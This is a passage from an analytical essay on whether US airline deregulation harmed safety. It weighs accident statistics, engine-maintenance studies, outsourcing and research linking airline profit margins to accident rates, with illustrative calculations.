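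Safety inspection weakened too. The number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and an FAA official admitted that the agency had left most routine inspections undone while it certified new airlines. Moses and Savage blame this on the government rather than on deregulation, because Congress could have paid for more inspectors.

The distinction matters for policy, but it is less clear in the figures. The number of large jet airlines grew from 60 to 148 over the same years. If the ratio refers to those airlines, their growth would have lowered it from 4 to about 1.6 even without staff cuts. In that case, deregulation caused most of the decline. The accident record therefore shows the combined effect of more competition and thinner inspection, which did not produce a visible rise in accidents. The FAA began a series of large safety audits in 1984 and fined several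 well-known airlines. Savage thinks nobody will ever know how close the country came to a higher accident rate before then.

Deregulation also contributed to congestion. Scheduled departures rose by 44 percent between 1978 and 1987, and airlines concentrated them at hub airports, where passengers changed planes. No major airport opened between Dallas-Fort Worth in 1973 and Denver in 1995. The obvious danger was a collision. Moses and Savage report that near midair collisions per departure were 41 percent higher in 1987 than in 1980, though they had fallen steeply in between.

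McKenzie argues that counts of near misses are unreliable because they depend on what pilots choose to report. Until 1971 the FAA promised not to punish pilots who reported a near miss. When it withdrew the promise, reports fell from 1,350 to 231 in one year. Reports also rose after collisions and news coverage. They reached 1,058 in 1987 but fell to 456 in 1990, fewer than the 504 in 1978, despite much heavier traffic. Midair collisions became rarer throughout the 1980s. Controllers had also begun to hold planes on the ground when they expected congestion at the destination, so some delays were a safety measure.

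Economic conditions may also have affected accidents. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) found that US airlines had more accidents and incidents when fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock-market volatility rose. The 1979 oil shock came just as airlines were adjusting to deregulation, and fuel became cheaper afterwards. Someone comparing accident rates before and after 1978 could easily attribute some of the effects of fuel prices to deregulation.

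Stamolampros also criticises earlier studies for treating deregulation as a single event. The change was gradual, and McKenzie points out that the Board had begun to relax its rules before the Act. He adds that the old system would also have changed over time. Regulators might have raised fares too slowly during the oil shock, leaving airlines with too little money for safety. This is speculative, as is any assumption that regulation would have continued unchanged.

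### Damage that arrives late

John Nance's argument about a safety buffer would explain why accident rates stayed low at first. In 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines flying lower on maintenance* reported a similar warning from safety experts, who believed the industry was "coasting on a rapidly thinning margin of safety". The good record of the early 1980s partly fits this view, since the Flight Safety Foundation (1991), an independent safety organisation, suggested that airlines were benefiting from work done in the 1970s, such as training crews to cooperate better in the cockpit. Moses and Savage also cite reports that the average pilot had become less experienced even as accidents declined.

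Nance's critics thought the argument was a way to avoid inconvenient evidence. *Crashing for Dollars?*, a review of his book in *Reason*, pointed out that all but two of the dozen accidents he examined happened before deregulation. When Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith repeated the warning in the 1990s, *Reason*'s *Plane Truth* (1994) mocked them for predicting a day of reckoning that never came. Savage was more sympathetic. He was sceptical of the phrase "margin of safety" but accepted that cuts in training or maintenance might take time to cause accidents.

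How long the delay could last depends on how quickly the buffer wears out. Suppose it starts at 1, loses a share d of its value each year, and airlines spend just enough to keep it level. If they then cut that spending by 20 percent for good, the buffer after t years is

0.8 + 0.2(1 − d)ᵗ

and eventually settles at 0.8. With d at 10 percent, about 41 percent of the loss has occurred after five years, 65 percent after ten and 88 percent after twenty. With d at 5 percent, only 40 percent has occurred after ten years, but 86 percent has occurred by 2017. These rates are invented, but they show that the full damage could take decades to appear.

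The later data are mostly reassuring. US airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, according to official figures reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). The share of accidents that were fatal fell from 12.5 to 4.1 percent, and the later period had one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours.

The total number of accidents per departure stayed roughly the same. Savage's figure for 1992 to 1996 was 2.98 per million departures. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reported a rate of 2.6 for scheduled flights in 2009, and it later reported a rate of 3.1 for large carriers in 2014, when they had no fatal accidents. The levelling-off that worried Savage lasted for decades, while fatal accidents became much rarer. This suggests that many of the remaining accidents were hard for airlines to prevent.

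These comparisons are not exact because the government changed the category in 1997, when it moved most commuter flights under the stricter rules for large airlines and began counting the two groups' accidents together. Total accidents in the official series, *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, rose from 37 in 1996 to 49 in 1997. Commuter flights had been riskier, so the change should have made the later record look worse, which makes the fall in fatal accidents more impressive.

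No one died on board a scheduled US airline in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. One collision cannot establish a new trend, and this one is poor evidence about what airlines spend on safety because it involved a military helicopter.

Fatal airline accidents had become much rarer by the 2000s. They should have become more common if airlines had been relying on a safety margin built up before 1978, so the simple form of Nance's argument is wrong. A weaker form could still be true, because airlines fitted equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision and regulators tightened the rules for commuter flights. These improvements could have outweighed some earlier neglect, but the accident totals don't show that they did.

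### How much harm the totals could hide

Fatal accidents are so rare that a moderate increase in risk would be very hard to detect. Savage gives a rate of 0.34 fatal accidents per million departures for 1992 to 1996, and his figures imply about 8 million departures a year. That makes 2.7 fatal accidents a year, or about 27 in a decade. If accidents are independent, the number in a decade will typically vary by about 5, the square root of 27. A 20 percent increase in risk would also add about 5 accidents, about as many as the usual chance variation.

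Even a researcher who knew exactly how many fatal accidents to expect without deregulation would detect such an increase only about one time in five, using the customary 5 percent test. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 75 years of data. In Oster and Zorn's results, even a 42 percent fall in the large established airlines' fatal accident rate between the two periods was not statistically significant. Deaths vary more than fatal accidents because a single crash can kill hundreds of people.

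A researcher who counts all accidents has a much better chance of detecting an increase. At 2.98 accidents per million departures, airlines would have about 238 accidents in a decade, with a typical variation of about 15. A 20 percent increase would add 48, roughly three times that variation, and the researcher would detect it about 85 percent of the time.

But this calculation again assumes that the researcher knows how many accidents would have happened without deregulation. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether the accident rate would have fallen by 5 or by 7 percent a year. After ten years, the first expects a rate 24 percent higher than the second does. That gap is larger than the effect they are looking for, and it grows with each additional year of data.

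The totals can still rule out the worst predictions. If the risk of a fatal accident had doubled from its level before deregulation, the increase would have been several times larger than chance variation and obvious in any of these studies. It remains possible that accident rates would have fallen somewhat faster if the CAB had stayed in control.

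## Aircraft maintenance under competition

Accident totals could hide a moderate increase in risk, so maintenance records are a more direct test of whether airlines cut safety investment under competition (premise 2). Airlines overhauled their jet engines less often after 1978 and, according to press reports, spent less on maintenance per flight hour. Economists disagree about whether airlines had cut work of little value or had begun to use up a safety margin.

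### Longer intervals between overhauls

*Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance* (Kennet, 1993) examines records from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. According to Rose, Kennet had the complete maintenance histories of 42 engines at seven airlines.

Kennet found that engines ran significantly longer between overhauls after deregulation, even when he controlled for other influences. He then tested whether deregulation had made engines more likely to shut down in flight, and found no such effect. Shutdowns are a useful warning sign because they are much more common than crashes, as an airliner can normally land safely after losing one engine.

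With only 42 engines, however, the study could have missed a moderate increase in shutdown risk. Suppose the engines had 30 shutdowns before deregulation and flew the same number of hours afterwards. A 20 percent increase would add about six shutdowns, and a test at the usual 5 percent significance level would detect it only about one time in nine. The same test would detect a doubling almost nine times in ten. Kennet's result is therefore good evidence against a sharp deterioration but weak evidence against a small one.

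Kennet (1994), in *A Structural Model of Aircraft Engine Maintenance*, examined how airlines decided when to overhaul an engine. In his model, an airline repeatedly chooses between running an engine longer, which risks failure, and paying for an overhaul, which restores the engine. The airline picks whichever has the lower expected cost over time. The model fitted the 42 engine histories after deregulation but not before it.

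A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this finding means. Suppose an overhaul costs C, a shutdown costs the airline F, and the risk of a shutdown rises steadily with the hours since the last overhaul. If the airline overhauls the engine every T thousand hours, its average cost per thousand hours is

C/T + aFT

where a measures how quickly the risk rises. The cheapest interval is T* = √(C/(aF)). Let C be $400,000, F be $2 million and a be 0.002:

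| Hours between overhauls | Overhaul cost per 1,000 hours | Shutdown cost per 1,000 hours | Total | Shutdowns per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 2 |
| 15,000 | $26,700 | $60,000 | $86,700 | 3 |

An airline that had been overhauling its engines every 5,000 hours could cut its costs by a fifth by doubling the interval, but it would have twice as many shutdowns. Minimising costs can therefore mean accepting more shutdowns as well as removing waste. F includes only the airline's own losses from a failure. If competition reduced the profit at stake and F fell to $1 million, the cheapest interval would rise to about 14,000 hours. Kennet's model could therefore fit either an airline that had become more efficient or one that had less to lose from a failure.

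### Waste or a safety margin

Kennet thought that airlines had responded to competition by choosing better service times, and had perhaps improved the quality of the work by paying less attention to minor problems between scheduled workshop visits. Moses and Savage similarly suggested that regulated airlines might have kept too many maintenance bases and mechanics. On this view, many of the old overhauls did little to prevent failures, and some may have caused them, since mechanics can fit a part incorrectly.

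Alternatively, the frequent overhauls may have been part of the safety buffer that John Nance described, and airlines may have given up some of it to save money. Ignoring minor problems is also harder to call efficient if some of them later become serious.

Kennet's data show no rise in shutdowns, which supports his view. If the risk had risen with running time as steeply as in the table, shutdowns should have become noticeably more common. But a small or delayed increase would also fit his data, and because all seven airlines went through deregulation at the same time, it is hard to rule out the effects of other changes in the industry.

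More detailed engine data could help settle the question. If engines were no more likely to shut down in the added hours than before them, the earlier overhauls had been unnecessary. If shutdowns became more likely, or mechanics began to find parts worn beyond their limits, airlines had been reducing their safety margin. All airlines gain by ending unnecessary work, so if the longest extensions were concentrated at airlines short of cash, that would suggest that financial pressure was behind the decision. The replication data for Kennet's 1994 paper are publicly available, so researchers could examine at least some of these patterns.

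Records of minor faults would provide a larger sample, but regulators in the 1980s made little use of them. Moses and Savage noted in 1990 that nobody had yet analysed the government's extensive file of reports on engine shutdowns and similar faults. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987) told Congress that the FAA had no method for measuring the safety of airline maintenance. A year later, GAO thought the FAA's inspection results could measure maintenance quality if the agency corrected problems with the data. Some regulators now publish better indicators. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Aircraft maintenance* (2025) gives both the number and average severity of reported maintenance incidents, which makes it easier to distinguish more diligent reporting of trivial faults from a real decline in safety.

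### Accidents that began with equipment failure

If airlines had neglected maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a larger share of all accidents. Oster and Zorn tested this by assigning each accident to one of eight causes. They counted an accident as an equipment failure if a mechanical or electrical fault started the chain of events, even if a pilot's mistake made the outcome worse. They did not judge whether better maintenance would have prevented the fault.

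Among the large established airlines, the rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell 71 percent, from 1.49 per million departures in 1970–78 to 0.43 in 1979–85. The rate for all accidents fell 54 percent, from 5.28 to 2.42. The share of accidents that began with equipment failure therefore fell from 28 percent to 18 percent.

Part of the improvement may be due to better aircraft. Oster and Zorn acknowledged that any trend in equipment failures could reflect either maintenance or design.

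The comparison with other causes is also uncertain, because investigators had not yet published findings on nine accidents from 1984 and 1985, and Oster and Zorn classified these as "other". Their published rates imply that the established airlines had about 12 equipment-failure accidents in roughly 28 million departures. If all nine unexplained accidents had also involved these airlines and begun with equipment failure, the rate would have been about 0.76 per million departures rather than 0.43. Even under this extreme assumption, the rate would have fallen by about 49 percent, though no faster than the rate for accidents as a whole.

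Maintenance causes too few accidents for the overall accident rate to be a sensitive test of maintenance quality. Robichaud's *The contribution of maintenance to aviation risk* links maintenance to 7 percent of aviation accidents and 16 percent of deaths since 1962. If maintenance-related accidents rose by 50 percent, total accidents would therefore rise by only 3.5 percent.

### Reports of cuts in the 1980s

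Journalists and pilots gave a much less reassuring account. In 1986 two Los Angeles Times reporters spent months investigating airline maintenance with the help of air-safety analysts. According to *Warning Signals*, the newspaper's editorial on their findings, airlines were spending less on maintenance per flying hour, using substantially fewer mechanics, leaving seemingly minor defects unrepaired for longer, and lobbying the FAA to allow more time between inspections or replacements of major components. The airlines replied that they were doing more preventive maintenance and getting more for their money.

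Kennet later described longer maintenance intervals and less attention to minor defects as possible improvements. The newspaper and the economist may have observed the same behaviour and judged it differently. The editorial's evidence on rule-breaking is harder to explain as efficiency. Federal inspectors had checked more than 300 airlines and found a "high rate" of non-compliance with FAA standards. They looked more closely at 43 airlines and penalised 16. But the editorial did not compare these results with inspections before 1978, so it does not show that compliance had worsened.

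Card (1986), in *The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics*, estimated that deregulation shifted 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs from the large trunk airlines to smaller ones. In data from the trunk airlines alone, part of this shift would look like a cut in maintenance across the industry.

The shift would still matter if smaller airlines maintained their planes less well. Oster and Zorn's figures show no sign of this among jet airlines. From 1979 to 1985, equipment failures caused 0.59 accidents per million departures at the trunk airlines, 0.11 at the smaller local-service airlines and 0.30 at other jet airlines, including new entrants. But the last two rates represent only about one accident each, so they could easily have been higher by chance.

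The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, surveyed its members in 1986. Savage reports that about half thought their aircraft had too many deferred repairs, and a similar share thought their aircraft had become less airworthy since deregulation. Ten percent said they were frequently pressured to fly in breach of the minimum equipment list, which specifies what may be out of order when a plane takes off, and another 40 percent said they sometimes were. Nearly 70 percent blamed financial pressure, at least in part, for a decline in safety.

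Deregulation threatened pilots' pay and working conditions, which gave them reason to think badly of it, so the survey is not neutral evidence. Their answers about what they had experienced, such as pressure to fly with faulty equipment, are more informative than their answers about deregulation's overall effect. But a single survey cannot show whether the pressure had increased, and pilots' memories of the years before 1978 may have been too favourable.

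In a survey of pilots, Moses and Savage found that those at airlines that had lost money between 1980 and 1985 were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety. Pilots' opinions of maintenance were also closely related to their employer's finances. Resentment over pay cuts or fear of losing their jobs could explain this difference between airlines, since both were probably more common at airlines in financial trouble, but a general dislike of deregulation could not. The survey gives some support to the idea that financially weak airlines skimp on safety, but it does not measure by how much.

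### Why spending can mislead

Lower maintenance spending, interpreted in the 1986 reports as a sign of less careful maintenance, can also result from lower wages. Card estimated that the movement of jobs to smaller airlines reduced mechanics' average earnings by as much as 5 percent, though wages at the trunk airlines changed little. If wages made up half of maintenance costs, a 5 percent drop in earnings would reduce spending by 2.5 percent even if mechanics worked the same hours.

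Maintenance costs also depend on the age and type of aircraft. Moses and Savage noted that the latest twin-engine jets needed much less maintenance than earlier models. The consultancy AirInsight's *What is the Optimal Time Period for a Commercial Airliner* gives an industry rule of thumb that maintenance costs rise by 1 to 1.5 percent for each year after an aircraft's twelfth. By that rule, a 20-year-old plane costs 8 to 12 percent more to maintain than a 12-year-old one. The Los Angeles Times reported that the average age of planes was rising in 1986. If so, airlines should have been spending more per hour to maintain the same standard, which makes the reported cuts more worrying.

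Airlines can also spend more on maintenance without becoming safer. Oliver Wyman's *Reviving the Commercial Aircraft Supply Chain* reports that late deliveries have forced airlines to keep older aircraft in service, and estimates that supply problems, including the resulting maintenance, could cost airlines more than $11 billion in 2025.

An airline's total maintenance cost can change much more than its spending on airframes and engines. Aviation Week's *Maintenance Trends of U.S. Network and LCC Carriers* puts American Airlines' maintenance cost per seat-mile (one seat flown one mile) at 1.07 cents in 2000, 1.30 cents in 2002 and 0.99 cents in the first half of 2005. Work on airframes and engines made up 0.66, 0.70 and 0.59 cents of those totals, so most of the rise and fall came from other maintenance costs. Costs per seat-mile also rise when an airline flies less but still has to pay for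 its hangars, as happened after the attacks of September 2001.

Efficiency, by contrast, lowers maintenance spending. Longer overhaul intervals reduce spending whether or not the abandoned overhauls were useful. Aviation Week's *Real MRO Unit Costs Dropped Significantly For U.S. Airlines In 2018* reports that US airlines' inflation-adjusted maintenance costs per seat-mile fell that year, even though mechanics' real pay rose. Airlines must have used less labour or saved elsewhere, but the total does not show whether they gave up any safety.

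Even so, *The Effect of Line Maintenance Activity on Airline Safety Quality* (Rhoades, Reynolds and colleagues, 2005) found that higher maintenance spending at major US airlines went with more line maintenance, the checks and repairs that mechanics do between flights, and with better overall safety. The study considered the airlines in light of the financial crisis that followed the 2001 attacks. *Service and safety quality in US airlines*, which examined trends from 1987, also found that safety improved as maintenance spending increased.

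These results could be consistent with Kennet's. Airlines that were overspending in 1978 could have made their first cuts harmlessly, but after two decades of competition they may have had little waste left, so further cuts would have been more likely to affect useful work. The studies also found only an association between spending and safety, so well-managed airlines may have spent more but been safer for other reasons.

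### Outsourced maintenance

Since the 1980s, airlines have moved much of their maintenance to outside companies, known in the US as repair stations. *The Impact of Offshoring Aircraft Maintenance to Foreign Repair Stations* (2018), a paper by the mechanics' union TWU Local 514, cites government data showing that the outsourced share of maintenance costs rose from 20 percent in 1990 to 47 percent in 2016. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2016) found a higher but steady share, between 58 and 64 percent, at 28 US airlines from 2010 to 2014. The two sources evidently measured the share differently, but both indicate that outside companies now do about half the work or more.

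Lower labour costs were a major reason airlines outsourced maintenance. Sheehan, Bliss and Depperschmidt (2018), in *Enhanced, Risk-Based FAA Oversight on Part 145 Maintenance Practices*, cite savings of up to 67 percent. At that rate, an airline that outsourced half its maintenance work would cut its maintenance labour bill by about a third, even if mechanics spent as long on each plane. The effect on safety depends on whether the contractors are as skilled and as closely supervised as the airline's own staff.

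The airline industry maintains that outsourced maintenance is safe. In *Reinvest in America's MRO*, May (2009), then head of the US airlines' trade association, pointed out that accidents with maintenance as a probable cause fell from 0.05 per 100,000 departures to zero between 1997 and 2007, as outsourcing increased. At 10 million departures a year, that is a fall from about five accidents a year to none. The decline is hard to reconcile with a large loss of safety, but newer aircraft could account for some of it. AviationPros' *Skies Safer, Despite Airline Woes* reports that one analyst credited new aircraft with reducing the maintenance each plane needed. It also reports that Delta had about 40 employees overseeing its contractors and inspected every overhauled plane before returning it to service.

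In the Air Midwest accident, a contractor's mechanic was working a 14-hour shift and adjusting the control cables on that type of aircraft for the first time, according to AVweb's *Dangers Aloft*. Sheehan and colleagues cite FAA data on 34 emergency landings between 2007 and 2014 that followed errors in outsourced maintenance, 19 caused by engine failures and 15 by landing-gear faults. That is about four a year, but without a comparable figure for work by airlines' own mechanics, it does not show that outsourcing was more dangerous.

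The evidence of weak inspection is stronger. In 2003 the Transportation Department's inspector general found problems such as improper parts and faulty equipment at 18 of 21 repair stations, and attributed them partly to inadequate FAA oversight. According to Sheehan and colleagues, the FAA continued to concentrate on airlines' own workshops even though more than 70 percent of the work took place elsewhere. Five of the 12 repair-station managers they interviewed in Oklahoma described FAA oversight as weak. An airline remains legally responsible for the condition of its planes even when contractors repair them, so it has a reason to supervise those contractors. But outsourcing makes it harder for inspectors to observe the airline's safety effort.

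## Profit margins and accident rates

If competition harms safety by reducing profits, airlines should have more accidents when their margins are thin. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US airlines and found a modest link, mainly among the smaller ones. Some later studies agree, but others found no link or a different pattern. None of them measured how much competition had lowered margins.

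### How Rose tested the link

Rose compared each airline's accidents in every year from 1957 to 1986 with its operating margin the year before. Accidents cost an airline money, so a low margin in the same year might result from the accidents rather than cause them. Using the previous year's margin reduces this problem and allows time for any cuts in safety spending to take effect.

The airlines averaged only 1.35 accidents a year each. Ordinary regression handles such small counts badly, so Rose used a Poisson model, which is designed for rare events. It assumes that each flight has a small chance of an accident, and that an airline's expected number of accidents in a year is

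departures × exp(year effect + b × last year's margin + other factors)

Here b measures how the accident rate changes with the margin. The year effect captures anything that changed for all airlines at once, such as better radar or the loss of air traffic controllers in 1981. The other factors are the average length of the airline's flights, its accumulated flying experience, the share of its flights that were international and whether it was Alaskan. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, so ignoring geography could have badly distorted the comparison.

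Rose estimated b at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. By this estimate, a margin one standard deviation higher (7.6 percentage points in these data) goes with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents (0.969 × 0.076). At the average accident rate for 1981 to 1986, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the same 7.6-point increase in margin runs from about 15 percent fewer accidents to slightly more accidents, so the result narrowly fails the usual 5 percent significance test. In her 1991 survey, Rose put the effect of 5 extra points of margin at about 5 percent fewer accidents of all kinds and more than 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The estimate for fatal accidents is much less precise because the average airline had one only once in six years.

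### Good managers and bad years

Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe. In that case, profitable airlines would have fewer accidents even if a fall in profits did not cause more.

To test this explanation, Rose added carrier fixed effects, which compare each airline with its own average rather than with other airlines. If one airline always earns 10 percent and has few accidents, while another always earns 2 percent and has many, comparing the two would suggest that profit matters. With fixed effects, they provide no evidence either way, because neither airline's margin changes. The estimate depends on whether an airline has more accidents after its own less profitable years. Rose found that the link between low profits and accidents became stronger and more precise, so lasting differences in management cannot explain it.

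Changes in management could still explain why accidents rise after profits fall. A poor chief executive may reduce profits first and raise accidents a year later, even if the airline has enough money. A long run of accidents could also lower one year's margin and continue into the next. This second problem was probably small in Rose's data, because the part of an airline's accident record that the model left unexplained was only weakly related from one year to the next.

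### Small airlines and large ones

Rose then divided the airlines by size. The table shows the change in accidents and reported incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, comparing each airline with its own average. An incident is a hazardous event that causes no death, serious injury or major damage.

| Departures a year | Airlines | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
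| Under 75,000 | 15 | −2.7% | −4.1% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | −0.7% | +0.7% |

For the six largest airlines (American, Delta, Eastern, TWA, United and USAir), the effect of profit margins on accidents was too small to distinguish from zero. Rose suggested that the FAA may watch large airlines more closely, and that they can borrow more easily when profits fall. Outsiders can also judge large airlines' safety better, because these airlines fly enough for a change in their accident rate to be noticeable.

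The accident data alone do not prove that size matters, since Rose could not rule out an equal effect in all three groups. She had found a different pattern in her 1987 paper, which sorted airlines by type. Higher margins went with fewer accidents at the large trunk airlines, though not significantly so, and with more accidents at the smaller local-service airlines. That analysis used a cruder statistical method, but it makes the size pattern less certain.

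Incidents provide stronger statistical evidence than accidents because they are much more common, at 87 per million departures compared with about 3. Incident rates differ clearly between small and large airlines. However, airlines have some discretion over what they report, and careful ones may report more. International flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the incidents that Rose's model predicted for similar domestic flights, which probably reflects underreporting more than exceptional safety.

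Rose argued that poor reporting would probably hide the link between low profits and incidents rather than create it. If struggling airlines didn't report their incidents, low profits would appear to go with fewer incidents. But the FAA's file also included incidents its own staff had recorded. If inspectors watched struggling airlines more closely, they would have recorded more incidents there even if the flying was no more dangerous.

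Other measures of financial health gave confusing results. Small airlines reported more incidents when they had more working capital or when their earnings covered their interest payments more comfortably. If a shortage of cash were causing the incidents, they should have reported fewer in both cases. The incident data therefore support a link with profit, but the reason for that link remains unclear.

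Maintenance spending, the most obvious explanation, does not easily account for the link between profit margins and accident rates either. In the 1987 paper, Rose found that airlines with low maintenance spending per mile usually had half to two-thirds the accident rate of those with high spending. She thought international airlines might account for part of this, since they tended to have both higher maintenance costs and more accidents. Older aircraft could have the same effect.

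### Whether the link continued after deregulation

Savage pointed out that three quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, richer airlines may have bought the safer second generation of jets sooner. If so, profit would still have paid for safety, but through a change in technology that was largely complete by 1978. The finding would be weak evidence about airlines that already flew jets and had to decide how well to maintain them.

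Rose's 1987 results do not fit this explanation well. The link between profit and accidents was strong from 1955 to 1964, absent from 1965 to 1974, and strong but imprecise from 1975 to 1982. Second-generation jets such as the Boeing 727 and the DC-9 entered service in the mid-1960s, so if Savage is right, the link should have been strongest in the middle period. The first jets, which arrived in the late 1950s, could account for the early result but not the late one. But all three estimates are rough. When Rose later compared ten-year periods before and after deregulation, higher margins went with fewer accidents in both, but neither estimate was precise enough to be conclusive.

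Later data answer the objection better. In *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) also found that lower profits went with more accidents. According to Savage, they studied 12 major and 18 regional airlines from 1980 to 2002, all after deregulation. The link was significant at the 5 percent level overall and at the 10 percent level for regional airlines, but not for the majors, which closely matches Rose's pattern.

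William Evans had obtained an almost identical estimate in 1989, using data on 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987. Rose notes that his estimate was less precise than hers, and that he used margins from the same year as the accidents. Some of the link might therefore reflect the cost of the accidents.

Savage took Rose's finding seriously. He thought the incident reports, his own analysis of the pilots' survey and conversations with people in the industry suggested that something was wrong at financially weak airlines in the early 1980s, including some famous ones. Yet the national accident rate did not rise, even though a recession had hurt profits throughout the industry. He attributed this either to luck or to a safety buffer from better years that struggling airlines were still drawing on.

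### Studies with different results

Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) found no significant link between profitability and accidents. According to Rose, Golbe compared 11 trunk airlines over two periods, 1963 to 1966 and 1967 to 1970, and more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents. The study had at most 88 yearly records, compared with 726 in Rose's main analysis, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size Rose found. It also covered mainly the type of airline for which Rose and others later found little or no effect. Golbe's result is therefore compatible with theirs.

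Georges Dionne and colleagues (1997) studied 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987, before Canada deregulated. Savage reports that they found no link between margins and accidents for large airlines, but that small airlines with higher margins had more accidents, the opposite of Rose's result. They also found that small airlines had fewer accidents when they spent more on maintenance. One possible explanation is that skimping on maintenance raises both an airline's margin and its accident rate. The same effect could bias Rose's results, in which case profitability would improve safety more than she estimated.

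Dionne and colleagues also found that airlines that owed more than they owned had worse safety than solvent ones, as theories of limited liability predict. Among small solvent airlines, however, those with more debt relative to equity were safer. The danger may therefore begin when an airline is close to failure, rather than increase steadily as its finances weaken.

According to BYU, Peter Madsen's university, his *Perils and Profits* (2013) covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. The likelihood fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that profits were above or below the target. Madsen attributes this to people taking more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it.

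Under this pattern, the effect of lower profits depends on where an airline starts. If profits fall from 20 percent above the target to 10 percent above, the accident risk rises by about 7 percent. If they then fall to 10 percent below the target, the risk rises further before returning to its level at 10 percent above. A study that tests only for a steady rise or fall could average these effects and find no relationship, which might explain some of the earlier disagreement.

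Madsen's sample included 915 accidents, and he found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents. But some of the accidents were as minor as a baggage cart hitting a parked plane, and the incident data have the reporting problems already described. His finding that airlines far below target were relatively safe also conflicts with Rose's finding that airlines had more accidents after unusually bad years, though the two studies cover different periods and measure financial trouble differently. Madsen describes the target in terms of an airline's own recent results, so if competition permanently lowered profits, targets would presumably fall too, and on his account lower margins would have no lasting effect on safety.

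### Fuel prices as a test of financial pressure

An airline's profits depend partly on its own decisions, but it cannot control the world price of fuel, so fuel prices are a useful source of financial pressure to study. Stamolampros compared them with monthly totals of accidents and serious incidents for the whole US industry from 1990 to 2014. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more of these events. The median month had five, so this is almost one extra event every two months.

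The timing is a weakness because the effect was not significant in the same month or after one or two months, and the one-month estimate had the opposite sign. Cuts might take a few months to cause accidents, but chance becomes a more plausible explanation when a researcher tries several delays and only one produces the expected result.

The effect also looks too large to result from lower profits alone. Stamolampros found that a 10 percent rise in fuel prices reduced airlines' profit margins by about 1 percentage point. By Rose's estimate, a fall of that size should increase accidents by about 1 percent, not 8 or 9. Either airlines respond much more sharply to fuel costs than to other losses, or something else was raising accidents at the same time.

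Stamolampros also tested whether managers' decisions or staff stress caused the additional accidents. Violations of workplace safety rules, used as a sign of managers' decisions, rose with fuel prices and helped to predict accidents. Employees' online ratings of their airlines, used as a sign of stress, did not. But the ratings covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so the study was much less likely to detect an effect of stress. The violations are also only indirect evidence of how well an airline maintains its planes.

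### From competition to lower margins

These studies connect financial pressure with accidents, but critics of deregulation claim that competition causes accidents. Their claim holds only if competition also lowered profit margins. Rose herself noted that her results could not settle the case for or against deregulation without an estimate of its effect on profits and evidence on whether regulated airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety.

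Lower fares don't show how much deregulation reduced airline profits, because regulated airlines had not earned unusually high profits from their high fares. Margins were thin after deregulation, averaging about 2 percent at medium-sized and large airlines and slightly below zero at small ones in Rose's incident data for 1981 to 1986. But those years included a recession, and nobody knows what the airlines would have earned if regulation had continued. The fall in profits is better documented in trucking.

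Rose's method would also miss part of the effect of an industry-wide fall in profit margins. If competition lowered every airline's margin equally and made all of them less safe, the year effects in her model would absorb the change. In her 1987 paper, Rose tested for such an effect by comparing the industry's average margin with its accident rate from 1956 to 1984. She found no sign that low profits harmed safety, but the test was weak because it had only one observation per year.

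Stamolampros came closest to testing competition directly, by including a standard index of market concentration in the analysis. The index rises when fewer airlines carry more of the traffic. Accidents were lower in months when concentration rose, as critics of deregulation would expect. This association was significant only at the 10 percent level in the main analysis, but at the 5 percent level in several other versions. The study linked concentration to accidents in the same month, which is too soon for most cuts in maintenance or training to affect safety. It also had no separate control for the time of year, so seasonal changes in schedules and weather could have influenced the result.

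A calculation shows how much harm Rose's estimate implies. Suppose competition lowered every airline's margin by 5 points, for example from 7 percent to 2 percent. The accident rate would then be multiplied by

exp(0.969 × 0.05) = 1.05

A 5 percent increase would add 1.2 accidents a year to the mid-1990s level of about 24. Accident rates were falling by 6.4 percent a year over the period Rose studied, so the increase would undo about nine months of improvement. At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, the increase would be about 11 percent, or 2.5 accidents a year. An increase of either size could easily go unnoticed in national totals.

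The effect on fatal accidents could be larger. If 5 extra percentage points of profit margin prevent 15 percent of them, losing 5 points would raise their number by about 18 percent. In the mid-1990s, that would have meant roughly one more fatal accident every two years. The estimate for fatal accidents is the most worrying of Rose's results, but also one of the least certain.

Savage made a similar estimate for airlines in financial trouble. In the mid-1990s, carriers that had recently been in bankruptcy protection operated about 960,000 flights a year. Savage assumed that their margins were two standard deviations below average, which on Rose's figures raises the accident rate by 14.8 percent. With 17.7 deaths per million departures, that gives

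0.96 × 17.7 × 0.148 = 2.5 additional deaths a year

Savage called the estimate crude. He calculated deaths using the effect for all accidents, and using Rose's larger estimate for fatal accidents instead would give about 8 deaths a year. But he also attributed all the financial trouble to deregulation, which raises the estimate, because some airlines would have struggled anyway.

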